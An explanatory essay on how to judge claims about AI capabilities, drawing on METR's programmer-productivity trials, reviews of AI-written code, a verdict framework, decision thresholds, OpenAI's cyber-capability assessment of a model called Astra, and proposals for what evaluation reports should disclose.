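Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible causes of the slowdown and found evidence for five:

- The programmers expected too much of AI.
- They already knew their projects very well.
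- The projects were large and complex.
- The AI was unreliable, and the programmers accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions.
- The AI lacked unwritten knowledge about how each project worked.

The researchers found evidence against six other causes, including an unfamiliar editor and programmers breaking the rules. The evidence was unclear on the remaining ten, including whether better elicitation would have helped. With so few tasks, they could not test 21 causes reliably, so they describe the analysis as speculative.

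METR then looked at another difference, the standard of success, in *Algorithmic vs. Holistic Evaluation* (2025). Claude 3.7 Sonnet worked alone on 18 tasks from two of the trial's projects, and 38% of its attempts passed automated tests. Researchers also reviewed 15 attempts by hand and found none that a project could accept without substantial extra work.

Together with METR's other results, this comes close to a crossed design.

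| | Marked by automated tests | Reviewed by people |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark tasks | About 50% on one-hour tasks in METR's own set | About half of the changes that passed SWE-bench Verified's tests were acceptable |
| Tasks from the trial's projects | 38% on tasks averaging 1.3 hours | 0 of 15 changes acceptable as they stood |

The two results from automated tests are similar, so the trial's tasks do not seem to have been unusually hard for the model. The large differences appear when people review the work. Most of the changes that passed the trial projects' tests lacked adequate documentation, and all lacked adequate tests of their own, which such projects require.

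The comparison is rough because the review of SWE-bench Verified covered different tasks and mostly newer models. Only 4 of the 15 changes that METR reviewed by hand had passed the automated tests. Even if half of all passing changes were acceptable, there would be a 1 in 16 chance that none of the four was acceptable. METR also used a basic harness and did not regard the results as an upper limit on what the model could do.

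A model can solve many tasks alone and still slow people down. Suppose a programmer needs 60 minutes for a task without AI. With AI, they spend 25 minutes writing instructions, waiting and checking the result, and if the result is unusable, they start again. When the AI produces usable work with probability p, the average time is

25 + 60(1 − p) minutes.

If the model passes the tests half the time and every passing result is usable, the average is 55 minutes and AI saves time. If only half of the passing results are usable, the chance of a usable result, p, falls to 0.25 and the average rises to 70 minutes. The benchmark score is 50% in both cases. These times are invented, and programmers can often repair a flawed result faster than they can start again. METR estimated that the four changes that passed the tests needed an average of 26 more minutes of work.

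### What the 2026 follow-up changed

In August 2025, METR began a second trial with newer tools, 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reports that the ten programmers who had taken part in the original trial were 18% faster with AI, with an interval from 38% faster to 9% slower. The new recruits were 4% faster, with an interval from 15% faster to 9% slower. Both intervals include zero effect.

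METR does not trust these estimates, because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and between 30% and 50% of the programmers METR surveyed said they had held back tasks they didn't want to risk doing without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made the problem worse. Some programmers also worked on other things while an AI agent was running, so their recorded times were unreliable.

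Holding back tasks can hide a large effect. Suppose a programmer has ten equally long tasks, and AI halves the time for four of them and makes no difference to the rest. AI then saves 20% of the total time. If the programmer submits only the six tasks that AI doesn't help with, the trial will show no saving.

The original trial had a smaller version of this problem. One participant, who wrote *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, held back tasks that seemed too important to do without AI. The participant also warned that it would be a mistake to still be citing the result three months later.

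METR thinks AI probably speeds up programmers more in early 2026 than it did in early 2025, but considers its own data very weak evidence of how much. The 19% slowdown was measured with experienced programmers working on familiar projects with early-2025 tools, so it is not an estimate of the effect of current tools.

Surveys alone aren't enough, since the programmers in the original trial misjudged the effect of AI by about 39 percentage points. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, and the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. When METR asked how much more valuable their work had become, the median answers were between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on the wording. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier trial, gave the lowest estimates of value.

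METR is considering shorter and better-paid experiments, and trials in which it chooses the tasks. Either could reduce the selection problem, but trials are slow. In a February post, METR (2026) notes that developers released four new frontier models while a biology trial was running. By the time a trial ends, its result may describe models that few people still use.

### Four verdicts on a capability claim

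After checking the results and running any feasible new test, evaluators can reach one of four verdicts. The examples in the table concern the claim that a model repairs about three-quarters of bugs like those in sets A and B.

| Verdict | When it applies | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Complementary | The results are sound, and a tested explanation accounts for the difference | Set B rises to 76% with the long-memory harness, mostly on bugs that had overflowed the other one |
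| Narrowed | Sound results support the claim for only part of its range | Set B stays at 42%, and nobody knows what makes its bugs harder |
| Unsupported | The results are sound but do not justify the claim or any useful part of it | Repeated runs of both sets swing between 80% and 30% with the same settings, and nobody can find the cause |
| Undecided | The results are too imprecise or too doubtful to judge the claim | Set B contains only 20 bugs and scores 60% |

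If the verdict is complementary, the evaluators need to restate the claim by condition. Here, they would report that the model repairs about three-quarters of the bugs in each set with the long-memory harness, but only 40% of those in set B with the short-memory one. Because they know why the results differed, they can also warn that the model will probably have trouble with long tasks in any harness that deletes history.

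Without such an explanation, the evaluators have to narrow their claim. If the score on set B stays at 42%, they can still say that the model repairs about 80% of bugs like those in set A, but they can't predict how it will do on a third set until they know how A and B differ.

An undecided claim also lacks support, but another test could settle it, so the evaluators should name that test, such as running set B again with 100 bugs. They should call a claim "unsupported" only when they have done the reasonable tests and still have too little evidence for it. Some specific claims are false, and the report should say so. If a developer claims that a model scores at least 75% on set B with either harness, the 40% result refutes that claim, whatever the model scores with the other harness.

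METR's trials show how a verdict can change over time. The claim that early-2025 AI tools made experienced programmers faster on projects they knew well was unsupported, and the first trial measured a slowdown. The same claim is undecided for the tools in the follow-up. The estimates lean towards time saved, but they leave out many of the tasks on which AI might have helped most.

### Two ways to protect a belief from the evidence

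Narrowing a claim is legitimate, but the claim's supporters can abuse it. Suppose a developer claims its model repairs software bugs. When the model fails on large programs, the developer says the claim was about small ones. When it fails on programs written in Go, the developer limits the claim to small Python programs, and then to small Python programs with clear bug reports. By the end, the claim covers little more than the tests the model has already passed.

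Luck alone can make such conditions look convincing. Suppose a model has an even chance of repairing each of 80 bugs, and someone uses three yes-or-no features to sort the bugs into eight groups of ten. There is a 36% chance the model will repair at least eight of the ten bugs in at least one group. A supporter could then report an 80% success rate on "short Python bugs with clear reports", although the model is no better at those than at the others.

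To test a new condition, evaluators should write it down, then run the model on fresh tasks that meet it and fresh tasks that do not. If the model succeeds on both kinds or fails on both, the condition was the wrong one.

METR's explanation of its follow-up differs from a rescue of this sort, though it could look like one because it suggests that AI saves more time on tasks the trial never measured. The programmers told METR that they were holding back tasks, METR didn't claim any particular size for the unmeasured effect, and a trial with fixed tasks could show that the explanation is wrong.

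The opposite mistake is to reject a claim because one poorly elicited run failed. Suppose evaluators think a model is equally likely to have or lack an ability. If a model with the ability would succeed in half of all reasonable set-ups, one failure lowers the probability that it has the ability from 50% to 33%. Five independent failures lower it to 3%, but five failures in one bad harness are not independent.

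Evaluators should ask whether a failed run gave the model a fair chance. In METR's review of code changes that passed SWE-bench Verified's tests, each model had only one attempt at each task, whereas a human programmer would usually get comments and revise the work. METR therefore does not claim that models can't write acceptable code. It thinks better prompting could fix many of the faults.

### How the costs of error shift the burden of proof

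People can agree about the evidence and still reasonably act on it in different ways. Suppose a safety team thinks that overlooking a dangerous capability would cost 19 times as much as taking needless precautions. If p is the probability that the model has the capability, precautions are worthwhile when

19p > 1 − p,

which is true when p is above 5%. A buyer might think that a bad purchase would cost four times as much as missing a good one. The buyer should then purchase only if p, now the probability that the model is good enough for the job, is above 80%. If both of them put p at 50%, the safety team should act and the buyer should wait.

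A safety team and a buyer need different amounts of evidence. One valid success disproves the claim that "the model cannot do this", so a single working attack can be enough for a safety team. A buyer who wants to be 95% confident that a model succeeds at least 95% of the time needs 59 successes in a row on tasks typical of the job, because 0.95^59 is just under 5%. If the model failed any of the 59, the buyer would need to run more tests.

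OpenAI faced this kind of decision in August 2026 with GPT-6 Astra, which it had not yet released. The company's Preparedness Framework sets out which capabilities require which safeguards. A model reaches the framework's Critical level for cybersecurity if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws (zero-days) of every severity in many well-protected real systems without human help. It also reaches that level if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when given only a general goal.

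On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) said that "we cannot rule out" this level. In the terms used above, the claim that Astra had reached it was undecided. OpenAI still paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements, and monitored the model whenever it worked as an agent. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), the framework also required the company to slow Astra's development until it had suitable safeguards. The burden of proof was on anyone claiming that the model was below the threshold.

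On 18 August, OpenAI still described the evidence as "preliminary" in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). By September it had done more tests. Its *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the model scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen the answers in training, so it built a new test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently, all in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome.

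On the new flaws, Astra succeeded much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol while generating far less text. It should have lost much of its advantage there if the perfect score had come mostly from memory. It also found and used two zero-days, whose solutions it could hardly have memorised. Experts then tested it on a well-protected browser and operating system, and it broke into both. OpenAI concluded that Astra had reached the Critical level.

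The evidence that Astra can find flaws in some systems is strong, though it comes from the developer. The evidence for "many" systems is weaker, because the announcement gives detailed results for only a few. OpenAI could reasonably decide not to wait for a longer list, because a mistake would have harmed the people at risk. But a security firm can't use the same results to estimate how often Astra would find the flaws in its own software.

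OpenAI released Astra despite the verdict, but delayed parts of its development while strengthening the safeguards. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) announced the launch on 3 September. The company limited access to the most advanced cyber capabilities and warned that its safeguards would sometimes interrupt legitimate work. The results in *Path to Astra* came from a version with special access, so the ordinary product may score much lower.

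### What a report should disclose

Readers can check a verdict only if they know how the evaluators reached it. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) offers a shared format and a public collection for results that evaluators now publish in many different forms. The format can hold individual answers as well as overall scores, which makes paired comparisons possible. Reuel and colleagues build on it to flag missing settings and differences between reported scores. The EvalEval Coalition, to which they belong, asks evaluators to disclose the sampling settings, reasoning budget, output length, harness and its version, handling of long histories, test set and number of attempts.

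Evaluators of dangerous capabilities can use the more detailed checklist in *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin and colleagues, 2025), which has 28 criteria for reporting chemical and biological tests. Developers may not want to publish everything about such tests, and *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) notes that several already share details privately with government institutes. If the tasks must stay secret, evaluators could still publish which ones the model passed, identified only by number.

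Current practice falls well short of these proposals. In Reuel and colleagues' collection, no result from a test of agents included either the evaluation plan or the limits on the run. For the 180 combinations of model and benchmark with results from both the developer and an outside group, the developers' results included none of the basic settings, and the outside groups' results included 16.6% on average. Some developers may have published the settings in documents that the collection does not cover.

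Settings alone are not enough when a report is meant to resolve a conflict. It should also include:

- the exact capability claim, with the model version and the dates of the tests
- the scoring rule, and the results for each task
- the number of runs the evaluators excluded, and why
- the predictions they made, and when they made them
- who ran and paid for the tests, and any connection with the developer
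- the verdict, and what new result would change it

Reuel and colleagues' format does not record commitments made before a run, which they leave to separate registers, so evaluators who use it should link to the registered prediction. If set B rises to 76% in the crossed design, a short verdict might read as follows.

> The claim was that this model repairs about three-quarters of bugs like those in sets A and B. The results are complementary. With the long-memory harness, the model repaired 78% of set A and 76% of set B. With the short-memory harness, it repaired 80% of set A but only 40% of set B. Before the last run, both laboratories agreed that a score of 66% or more on set B would count as evidence that the harness was responsible for the gap. Switching to the long-memory harness added 36 repairs on set B, 33 of them on bugs that had overflowed the short-memory harness. With 100 bugs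 in each set and one attempt per bug, chance could move any of the four scores by 8 to 10 points. The laboratories used the same model version, budget and scoring rule throughout and excluded no runs. The claim holds for these kinds of bugs when the harness keeps the full history. Nobody has tested it on other kinds. A score below 60% on 100 new bugs of the same kinds, with the long-memory harness, would reopen the question.
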